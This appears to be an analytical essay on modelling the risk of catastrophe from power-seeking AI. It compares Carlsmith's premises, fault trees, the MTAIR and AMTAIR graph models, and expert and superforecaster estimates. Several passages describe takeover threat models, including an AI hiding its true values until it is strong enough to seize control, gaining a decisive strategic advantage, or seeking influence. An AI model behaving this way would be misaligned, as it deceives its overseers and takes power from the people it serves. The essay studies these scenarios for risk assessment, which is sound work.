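Suppose a skeptic gives a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 but doesn't break that estimate into premises. A modeler wants to put it in the same table as the estimate from Carlsmith, whose six premise probabilities multiply to about 5.1%. Her total is roughly a fiftieth of his, so if the modeler uses his figures for five of her premises, her sixth figure must be about a fiftieth of his.

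| Premise that absorbs the difference | Carlsmith's figure | Figure the skeptic would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 1.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1.6% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 0.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1.3% |
| 5. It grows to full disempowerment | 40% | 0.8% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 1.8% |

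The third row assumes she is almost certain that alignment will be manageable, and the last assumes she thinks the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would almost never be a catastrophe, but she stated neither view. She might instead be moderately doubtful throughout, because cutting each of the six figures to about 52% of Carlsmith's value also gives 0.1%. Infinitely many other combinations give the same total, so it can't determine the six figures.

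The modeler's choice of which cell to fill affects how the skeptic's estimate responds to new evidence. Suppose everyone learns that APS systems are feasible, so that premise 1 becomes certain. If the modeler attributed her doubt to alignment, her risk estimate rises from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and she remains a skeptic. If the modeler attributed it to feasibility, her estimate rises to 7.9%, the same as Carlsmith's would be.

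The last row can also hide a mismatch between outcomes. A 1.8% probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe looks absurd. It would be understandable, though perhaps optimistic, if her 0.1% referred to extinction and she expected an AI in control to leave people alive. The modeler should find out what she was forecasting before changing any premise.

Rosenberg and colleagues provide some evidence about where real skeptics' doubts lie. Their median skeptic initially gave a probability of 0.10%, though for a narrower outcome and by 2100. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. That isn't the same as an APS system by 2070, but it means the first row of the table is unlikely to describe them. Some skeptics also argued that an AI would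 need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Carlsmith's chain has no separate premise about physical abilities, so even these skeptics' probabilities for all six premises would not have shown that this was one of their reasons.

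## Building one graph for rival arguments

A merged graph can include reasons that Carlsmith's chain leaves out. It is a single diagram of variables and arrows meant to represent the arguments of several camps. One of the earliest for AI risk has six conditions, and researchers used it to compare two experts who disagree about three of them. Later graphs were meant to cover most of the debate, and a language model drew the most recent.

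### Two experts in one fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) introduced ASI-PATH, a fault tree that models how artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause a global catastrophe. Fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to study nuclear plant safety. The bad outcome is at the top, and logic gates connect it to the conditions below that could produce it. An AND gate requires every condition below it to hold, while an OR gate requires at least one.

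The catastrophe in this tree starts with a "seed" AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over humanity to dominate the world, and then does great harm. Six conditions have to hold, all joined by AND gates:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
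5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) gave the first ones in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had published criticisms of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about conditions 3, 4 and 5.

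| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | A weak AI hides its real values until it is strong enough to take over | An AI with bad values gives itself away before it learns to deceive | 60% | 50% |
| 4. People fail to give it safe goals | Human values are very hard to instill, even with great care | They are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily so | 90% | 40% |
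| 5. It doesn't make its own goals safe | An AI protects the goals it has, since changing them would defeat them | Nearly all superintelligent minds converge on the same values | 95% | 50% |

With the other three conditions set to 100%, the risk is 51% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95) on Bostrom's arguments and 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) on Goertzel's. Most of this fivefold gap comes from conditions 4 and 5. Replacing only Goertzel's containment figure with Bostrom's raises the risk from 10% to 12%, while replacing only the figure for condition 4 raises it to 22.5%.

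Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves after reading what Bostrom and Goertzel had written. They say they put little effort into the numbers and meant them mainly as illustration, though Goertzel did comment on a draft. They weighted the two positions by how convincing they found each argument, giving Bostrom 10% of the weight on condition 3, 30% on condition 4 and 90% on condition 5. Averaging the two numbers for each condition with these weights, then multiplying the three averages, gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%. Equal weights give about 26%.

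They conclude that Bostrom and Goertzel would seem to agree that the risk is major, since even 10% is very high. But that agreement depends on setting several conditions to 100%, including that someone builds a seed AI, which they doubt is certain. If the chance of that were 10%, the two totals would fall from 50% and 10% to 5% and 1%. A skeptic like Narayanan or Kapoor would object to the whole self-improvement scenario, which the comparison takes for granted.

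The tree also leaves out part of Goertzel's own position. He thinks minds may converge on universal values that people wouldn't necessarily like, so an AI that started out with safe goals could drift toward unsafe ones. In the tree, this drift can't lead to catastrophe, because condition 4 requires that people failed to make the goals safe in the first place. On Goertzel's figures, people succeed 60% of the time and containment fails half the time, so a 10% chance of drift would add 3 percentage points to his 10% total. The tree needs another branch for this, because changing its six existing numbers wouldn't represent it properly.

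Even so, the tree helps explain a policy dispute. Bostrom has proposed physically isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel thinks an AI is safer if it develops in contact with many people. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail (condition 3), but it may deprive the AI of chances to learn human values (condition 4). Suppose confinement halves the probability of condition 3 and raises that of condition 4 to 95% on either view. The risk then falls from 51% to 27% on Bostrom's figures and rises from 10% to 12% on Goertzel's, so both could be reasoning correctly from what they believe. Baum and colleagues describe the trade-off but don't estimate its size.

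### A diagram of key hypotheses

The next attempt, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), left out the numbers and covered many more arguments. It diagrams the disputed claims that lead researchers to favor one argument about AI risk over another. Boxes represent hypotheses, arguments, approaches to safety and scenarios, and arrows show which ones favor or disfavor others.

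Each hypothesis is a question, such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals without limit, or whether current machine-learning methods will scale up to general human ability. Another is whether training will produce systems that themselves pursue objectives, perhaps different from the one the training rewarded, much as natural selection "optimized" for reproduction and produced humans, who often prefer pleasure. Researchers who disagree on that question can follow the arrows to see which safety approaches each answer supports.

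This format shows where people disagree without settling who is right. Readers soon found several gaps in the diagram. It covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, and it has no box for when AGI will arrive or for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. One reader expected an arrow to the box for a world with many powerful AIs from the box for machine learning scaling up to AGI, but found none. Another asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being economically outcompeted. Some months after publication, one of the two people who made the diagram replied that they were no longer certain of the original reason, and that a different arrow the reader had suggested was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

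Leaving out weak arrows is sensible in a diagram that people have to read, but it causes problems once someone adds probabilities. In a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of conditional probabilities for every node, a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on the probability of another. In the 2019 diagram, it might mean only that there was no room for the arrow. One reader began to rebuild the diagram in Bayesian network software to assign numbers, and stopped to ask whether a newer version existed.

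### MTAIR's modules

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to expand the 2019 diagram and turn it into a quantitative model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and the project continued with volunteers and grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and other sources. The team presented its model in a series of posts in 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

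Most boxes in the model's top-level diagram are modules, each containing its own graph of nodes and arrows. The model centers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team regards as a precursor to transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

| Module | Main question | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | Do evolution, the human brain, culture and the history of AI suggest that intelligence is easy to improve? | Paths to HLMI and takeoff |
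| Paths to HLMI | How and when will developers build it, given progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience? | Takeoff and the size of the leading project |
| Takeoff | Will progress jump or speed up sharply, and will there be one leading system or many? | Time to correct mistakes and the leader's advantage |
| Learned optimization | Will training produce systems with objectives of their own? | Whether people can correct HLMI and whether it seeks influence |
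| Safety research | Will particular research programs succeed? | Whether HLMI is aligned in advance or correctable later |
| Failure modes | Does one project take over, or do people lose control gradually? | The model's final outputs |

An arrow in this model means that information about the first node should change someone's estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. A falling barometer, for example, makes a storm more probable without causing it. This lets the team include arguments by analogy, but it limits the model's use for policy. Holding the barometer's needle still doesn't prevent the storm, and a modeler predicting what a new law would change can only follow arrows that stand for causes.

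Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson have long argued about whether AI will improve in sudden leaps. Yudkowsky has pointed to systems such as the Go program AlphaGo as evidence that large gains can come easily. Hanson has replied that if machine learning advanced by leaps, a few breakthrough papers would collect a hugely disproportionate share of its citations, which he doesn't think they do. The MTAIR team wrote such claims as propositions that could be true or false and gave each a node. Arrows lead from these nodes to the proposition that intelligence is hard to improve once AI reaches the HLMI level, on which much of the debate depends.

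The model separates the question of whether a claim is true from the question of how much it matters for AI. It does this with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple way of combining several pieces of evidence:

odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × P(E₁ | easy) / P(E₁ | hard) × P(E₂ | easy) / P(E₂ | hard)

Here "easy" means that intelligence is easy to improve at the HLMI level, and E₁ and E₂ are two claims. Suppose E₁ is the claim that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has the same basic design throughout. This would suggest that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence. Suppose also that a forecaster gives "easy" a 50% probability, and thinks a uniform neocortex has a 60% probability in an "easy" world and 30% in a "hard" one. Learning that the neocortex is uniform raises her probability of "easy" to 67%. A colleague who also starts at 50%, but doubts that brains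 tell us much about machines, might replace the 60% and 30% with 50% and 45%, and would go only to 53%. The model records both their agreement about the brain and their disagreement about its relevance.

The word "naive" refers to the assumption that the claims are independent once we know whether improvement is easy. If a second claim also doubles the odds, the first forecaster's probability rises to 80%. But if both claims reflect the same fact, it should stay at 67%. MTAIR risks some double counting because it has separate groups of nodes for the human brain and for human evolution, which produced that brain.

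Wording is another problem. One reader of the module asked whether a node about "ML" (machine learning) meant today's methods, the methods that will eventually produce HLMI, or all possible methods. Someone who thinks current methods are a dead end but expects a great breakthrough would answer differently for each. The same reader took Yudkowsky's comments on the language model GPT-3 to be about whether one simple program could acquire many skills. The team had read them differently, and its interpretation was part of the graph before anyone entered a probability.

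### From the neocortex to a takeover

A chain of claims connects the neocortex claim to one of MTAIR's catastrophes. If the neocortex is uniform, improvements in AI are more likely to be easy. Easy improvements make rapid recursive self-improvement more likely, which makes a fast takeoff more likely.

The path then divides, and one branch concerns whether HLMI is misaligned. In MTAIR, that requires that HLMI arrives, that nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and that people can't correct it as they go. A fast takeoff makes the last condition more likely because it leaves less time to notice bad behavior and stop it. Other modules affect this condition too. For instance, if training has produced a system that deceives its makers, they are less likely to notice a problem in the time they have.

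The other branch concerns power. Faster growth widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals, which makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. The team considers several routes to such an advantage, including manipulation. Its simple limiting case is a project that outgrows everyone else until it produces more than half of world output. A project that starts with 1% of the world economy, while the rest stands still, needs about 6.6 doublings to pass the halfway mark. That gives rivals more than six years to catch up if the project doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Governments, laws and competing AI systems can still block the leader, and MTAIR has a node for these "governing systems", which Carlsmith's chain lacks.

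An AND gate joins the two branches again. A catastrophe occurs in the model if the leading project gains and uses a decisive advantage and its interests are badly misaligned with humanity's. The misalignment could lie in the AI or in the people who control it, so this outcome includes deliberate misuse as well as AI rebellion.

MTAIR's other main outcome, loss of control, covers worlds in which no project gains a decisive advantage. It has three versions. In the first, AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and human control slowly fades. In the second, systems that seek influence fail together after society has come to depend on them. The third needs no technical failure, because competition between people using obedient AI destroys most of what they value. Something like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues later described could fit here, although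 its feedback loops would be hard to represent in a graph without cycles.

The team criticized this part of the model for separating the outcomes too sharply and for leaving out two possibilities: recovery from a temporary loss of control, and a world with some aligned and some misaligned systems. The workshop on Carlsmith's premises showed that forecasters want to consider that mixed world.

### The numbers MTAIR never collected

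MTAIR's first phase produced the map. In the second, which hardly began, experts were to provide probabilities for the map's nodes, and the software would sample from them thousands of times to estimate the chance of each outcome. Users would also be able to enter their own figures in place of the experts'.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team's 2021 post on collecting expert judgments, explains why they did not start by asking experts for probabilities. When everyone accepts a model's structure, researchers can ask experts for probabilities at each node and perhaps average them. In AI risk, people dispute the structure and the meaning of the terms, so an average might combine answers to different questions. The team decided to find out first how experts divide up the subject.

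Their main method was pile sorting, which they adapted from anthropology. Participants group cards with AI safety terms on them in whatever way seems useful, and explain why. They may add missing terms or copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer then compares participants' groupings to find differences in how they think. When the post was written, the team had tried this only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarize the results except in long discussions.

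The post also describes "meta-uncertainties" that the team planned to add, such as how reliable long-term forecasts are, whether the model's structure is right, and what it leaves out. These would have brought part of the outside view into the graph by letting a user who distrusts long-range forecasting lower her confidence in the model's other results.

In a comment on one of the posts, Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the team had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers but hadn't got to "much of the quantitative part" or to formal elicitation. The 2022 summary report describes an "initial" software version that can incorporate probability estimates, but it contains no set of expert figures for the map. Team members then built a much smaller numerical model that starts from Carlsmith's six premises. MTAIR's map is therefore not a suitable source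 for any probability of catastrophe.

Besides money, another obstacle was the number of probabilities a graph needs. A yes-or-no node with three arrows leading into it needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a node with ten arrows needs 1,024. Modelers can use formulas to reduce the number, but then they have to defend the formulas. The problem is still open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and that most current models assume the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. The paper is mainly about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons development, where there is far more data than on AI takeover.

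### Extracting graphs with a language model

Perhaps software can draw the graph if experts would take too long. *The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, the opening chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 master's-style project on this idea, estimates that a single MTAIR-style model takes dozens of expert-hours to build.

In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to cut this to minutes with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks.

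The system works in two stages. First, a language model extracts a text's claims and writes them in ArgDown, a notation for arguments, with each effect on one line and its causes indented below. Then the model adds probabilities in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown, and other software turns the result into a network. Because the stages are separate, a person can check the structure before the probabilities are added, and can tell a misplaced arrow from a misread probability.

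Meyer's main test was Carlsmith's argument, and he reports that the system extracted it successfully. This shows that the method can work, but the test was fairly easy. Carlsmith had already numbered his premises, stated what each depends on and given each a probability, while most writing on AI risk does none of this.

There is also no single correct graph to check an extraction against. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, illustrates this with a two-sentence claim that advanced AI will probably seek self-preservation and resources, and that without careful alignment this could be catastrophic. One reader might draw a chain of three nodes, from advanced AI to unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another might draw separate nodes for self-preservation, resources and the failure of alignment, each with its own arrow to catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable, but only the second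 graph lets a user change the probability that alignment fails without changing anything else.

To see how much people differ, Johannes and Jelena Meyer independently extracted graphs from the same texts. About 85% of their main causal relationships overlapped, as did about 70% of their nodes, counting differently worded nodes with similar meanings as the same. Their probability estimates correlated at only about 0.6. Two readers are a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible because authors usually say what leads to what and often express probabilities only in words such as "likely".

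On well-structured arguments, the software's F1 score for structure was about 0.75 to 0.80. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that were extracted, and a perfect score is 1. The software did about 20% worse on informal blog posts. Its probabilities came within 15 percentage points of experts' estimates in 70% of cases, but errors of that size can change the result a lot when probabilities are multiplied. If the software misread only the two 40% figures in Carlsmith's chain as 25%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.0%. If it misread them as 55%, the total would rise to 9.7%. Meyer calls the validation preliminary, and he never built the benchmark he wanted, with more than 100 arguments and several expert readings of each.

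AMTAIR was meant to compare different worldviews, but skeptical texts would be a harder test than Carlsmith's report. "AI as Normal Technology" gives no probability of catastrophe, so AMTAIR's second stage would have nothing to extract. Any figure the system supplied would be a language model's guess at a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give.

### Mixing parts of two worldviews

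Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection to this kind of work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that anyone who mixes parts of their view with parts of "AI 2027" risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They see each worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. The two sides also differ on which questions are useful. The "AI 2027" side asks them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, but they think such scenarios are useful only to someone who already shares that side's assumptions.

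Part of this objection concerns probability, since the number a person gives for one node depends on what she believes about the others. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can control AI without aligning it, but only after rejecting the idea of superintelligence. A modeler who combined that confidence with the superintelligent systems of "AI 2027" would get a low risk estimate that neither side had any reason to believe.

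The modelers can reply that a graph can show a disagreement without settling it. The MTAIR team treats the connections between nodes, as well as the nodes' values, as open to dispute, and writes in its post on elicitation that it isn't trying to find the "correct" answer to a debated question. This is a good reply if the modeler builds the graph in a way that keeps the rival structures separate.

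Suppose AI has begun to improve itself, and firms and governments have given AI systems wide control over important work. On one view, AI gains dangerous power through its capabilities, and on the other, through the control people give it. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Capability view | Permission view |
|---|---|---|
| What gives AI systems dangerous power | Self-improvement | Wide control granted by people |
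| Chance that they gain it | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that people then fail to take it back | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 30% | 1% |

One way to merge these is with shared nodes. The modeler draws one node for gaining power and one for failing to take it back, and averages the two views' probabilities at each. With equal weights, the averages are 35% and 30%, which multiply to 10.5%. The other way is to add a switch, an extra variable for which view is right, so that both nodes use the same view's column. With equal weights on the switch's two settings, the result is the average of the two views' totals, 30% and 1%, or 15.5%.

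The totals differ because the shared nodes allow two hybrids. In one, AI gains power as easily as in the capability view, but people recover as easily as in the permission view. The other swaps the two views. Together these hybrids get half the weight, although nobody has argued for either.

The choice between a switch and shared nodes also affects what the graph implies about policy. Suppose a law stops firms and governments from granting wide control. The risk falls to zero on the permission view and stays at 30% on the capability view. The overall risk falls from 15.5% to 15% with a switch and from 10.5% to 9% with shared nodes, so the law appears to remove three times as much risk with shared nodes. If AI systems did gain dangerous power, that would be evidence for the capability view. The chance of failing to take the power back would then rise from 30% to 44% in the graph with a switch,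 but stay at 30% in the graph with shared nodes.

The modeler also doesn't have to assign a weight to a switch. They can leave it unset and report 30% for one view and 1% for the other, as a map of a disagreement should. ASI-PATH has no such switch. Baum and colleagues' equal-weight estimate of 26% comes from averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's figures separately for each condition. If they had combined each man's three figures first and then averaged the two results, the estimate would have been about 31%.

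But some hybrids are coherent. Baum and colleagues mostly side with Goertzel on conditions 3 and 4 and with Bostrom on condition 5. That combination gets 57% of the weight in their calculation and implies a risk of 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so they can't hold that every part of their worldview depends on the rest.

The modeler therefore has to decide which disputes should share a switch. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale, which suggests a single switch for most of their view. Someone who thinks the issues are separate would give each its own switch. Ten separate yes-or-no switches produce 1,024 versions of the graph, nearly all of which mix the rival views. Modelers can't pick parts freely from each side, as the hodgepodge objection points out, but they need to settle case by case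 which parts depend on each other, and a graph is a reasonable place to record the answer.

### Who chooses the nodes

A switch can only choose between structures someone has drawn. The MTAIR team based its graph on a literature review and its members' own understanding, with feedback from outside researchers. Much of that literature comes from people who already take AI catastrophe seriously, and it is most detailed on the questions they debate with each other.

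The 2019 diagram leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the premise that people will deploy AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on how slowly hospitals, insurers and courts adopt new methods is directly relevant to this premise. A skeptic could therefore answer every question in the diagram without stating a main reason for her skepticism.

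MTAIR has nodes for two ideas close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Its general priors cover whether general intelligence is a coherent concept and whether things other than intelligence strongly limit what an agent can do. However, these nodes feed into the part of the model about how easily AI improves and how fast it takes off. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits apply later, between AI's capabilities and its power in the world. A skeptic could enter her true opinion about external limits and see it slow the modeled takeoff, when she meant that a fast takeoff wouldn't matter much.

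Asking more people doesn't automatically correct this. The MTAIR team noticed that people who aren't already concerned about learned optimization probably can't answer questions about it usefully, because the terms are unclear to them, and that this biases the results. If the modelers drop those people, only experts who found the question meaningful remain. Pile sorting was a promising response because participants could add their own cards, but it would have had to include skeptics from the start.

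The order of work matters because a team chooses the graph's structure before it estimates probabilities. Jackson and colleagues observe that structural choices are difficult to revisit once made, and that when groups model the same risk with different structures, even comparing their results is hard. A skeptic who joins only when the team starts asking for probabilities can assign low ones to the nodes other people chose, but can't easily add a node that her own argument needs.

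## Collecting numbers for one chain of premises

MTAIR's team never collected expert probabilities for its map, but Open Philanthropy collected them for Carlsmith's chain. The chain has six premises, few enough for one person to assign a probability to each after reading one report. The answers, from 2021 to 2023, show which premises people disagree about most. They also show that some people's views fit poorly into a chain that someone else designed.

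### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess a draft of the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, along with later ones by the forecaster Eli Lifland (added in 2022) and the philosopher Ben Levinstein (added in 2023). The twelve reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. Open Philanthropy used a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions* to ask them for "rough subjective probabilities", which it preferred to phrases such as "significant risk".

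The columns follow Carlsmith's premises: (1) APS systems are feasible by 2070, (2) there are strong incentives to build them, (3) alignment is hard, (4) power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage, (5) the power-seeking grows to full disempowerment, and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. The reviewers gave the totals themselves, and these don't always equal the product of their probabilities for the premises.

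| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | blank | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | blank | 2% |
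| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | >77% |

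The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest, mostly because of two figures from the philosopher David Thorstad. He gave a 0.1% chance that alignment is hard and a 0.5% chance that the damage would escalate to disempowerment. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. If both figures were Carlsmith's 40%, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%.

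Reviewers with opposite views can also reach similar totals. David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought hard-to-align systems would almost certainly cause great damage. The anonymous reviewer thought APS systems very likely and alignment probably hard, but expected smaller accidents to prompt corrections before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

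Some of the agreement in the table may be weaker than it looks, because the reviewers had read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own. Four of them repeated his 80% for premise 2, and Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. Reviewers who repeated a figure may have agreed with it after careful thought, or they may have had no strong view and kept it.

Three reviewers' answers did not fit the chain. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a three-premise version from the report's appendix. This version has no premise about incentives and merges the last three premises into one. Soares also replaced APS systems with his own concept, AI that can reason long and deeply enough to reach very dangerous technologies. His 85% is therefore the probability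 of a different event from the one in the other reviewers' first column.

Wallace left premise 6 blank. His other five figures multiply to 1.7%, so the product of all six would round to his stated 2% only if the missing figure were at least 88%. He may not have calculated his total that way, however. The second anonymous reviewer left premise 3 blank and gave premise 6 a probability far below 0.1%. Taken literally, this means the permanent disempowerment of humanity would almost never be a catastrophe. Carlsmith marked the answer as a possible misreading of the premise.

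Ben Garfinkel gave a probability for every premise but was unsure what premise 5 covered. He asked whether it included the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the copies count as human and how much people intended the change. He would consider it an edge case if people lost power through a long series of voluntary trades. Garfinkel also wondered whether an APS system had to be one unified AI or could be a large collection of separate programs that plans only as a whole, as a corporation does. He was more optimistic about the second kind, so his 15% for premise 3 depends partly on the mix of the two he had in mind.

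### The superforecasters' estimates

Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy funded Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, to collect their estimates for Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the results as of May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
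|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Full disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold, meaning that people would have both the means and the motive to build APS systems and would find them hard to align. The two running products are fairly close even after premise 4, which adds a trillion dollars of damage. Nearly all of the difference comes from premise 5, to which the superforecasters gave 5% and Carlsmith 40%. The superforecasters' 40% for premise 6 matters less, since replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% would raise their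 product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith also sees less reason to defer to forecasters on premise 6, because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises would come true, however, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians. This could mean that they hadn't properly assumed the earlier premises when judging the later ones. But it could also happen if every forecaster had been perfectly consistent, because the product of several medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a chain of two premises:

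| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median total is 9%. This gap doesn't show that any superforecaster was inconsistent. Checking that would require comparing each person's stated total with the product of the probabilities that person gave the two premises. Good Judgment also asked forecasters whether their product differed from the total they would have given directly, which is a better test than comparing medians.

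Good Judgment also asked them how likely an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. They said 6%. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the probability that it arrives by then and such a catastrophe follows by 2200 is about 2.4%. This doesn't contradict their 1% estimate for catastrophe by 2070, because it covers another 130 years.

The outcomes also differ. Carlsmith's path to catastrophe must include a trillion dollars of damage, which the AGI question does not require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly, and these two differ in all three. Their figures for the arrival of AI, 80% for APS systems by 2070 and 40% for AGI, are also compatible, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large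 a gap.

Some entries in the spreadsheet behind these results depend on Carlsmith's interpretation. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Another was originally recorded as giving 0.01% on several questions. After reading that person's review, Carlsmith replaced these entries with answers such as "No answer" and "Well below .5%". The spreadsheet contains only the forecasters' first, independent estimates. They then discussed the questions as a team, and other people joined. The May 2023 figures are medians of everyone's last forecast.

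Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on events decades away.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he stated a total of 65%. Medians can't explain the gap, because all the figures come from one person. If he keeps his 77% for premise 1, the other five would have to average almost 97% each to reach 65%. His objections to the report included worries about the multiple-stage fallacy and an argument for giving at least some weight to people more pessimistic than himself. His total may include adjustments for both, and readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he would have raised.

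Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, describes it in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, this reasoning implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

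Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways, and the most important is that people don't update enough on the earlier stages. Suppose companies and governments are either careful or careless, with equal probability. Each of three safeguards fails 90% of the time if they are careless and 10% of the time if they are careful. Each safeguard on its own has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these chances gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. But the failure of the first safeguard is strong evidence of carelessness. It raises the chance that the second fails to 82%, and if both fail, the third has an 89% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high as 12.5%.

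Forecasters may also leave out routes by which the outcome could happen without one of the listed stages. And they may be reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who enters about 50% for each of *n* stages will get about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Soares applies this to Carlsmith's report, where it would give about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the method.

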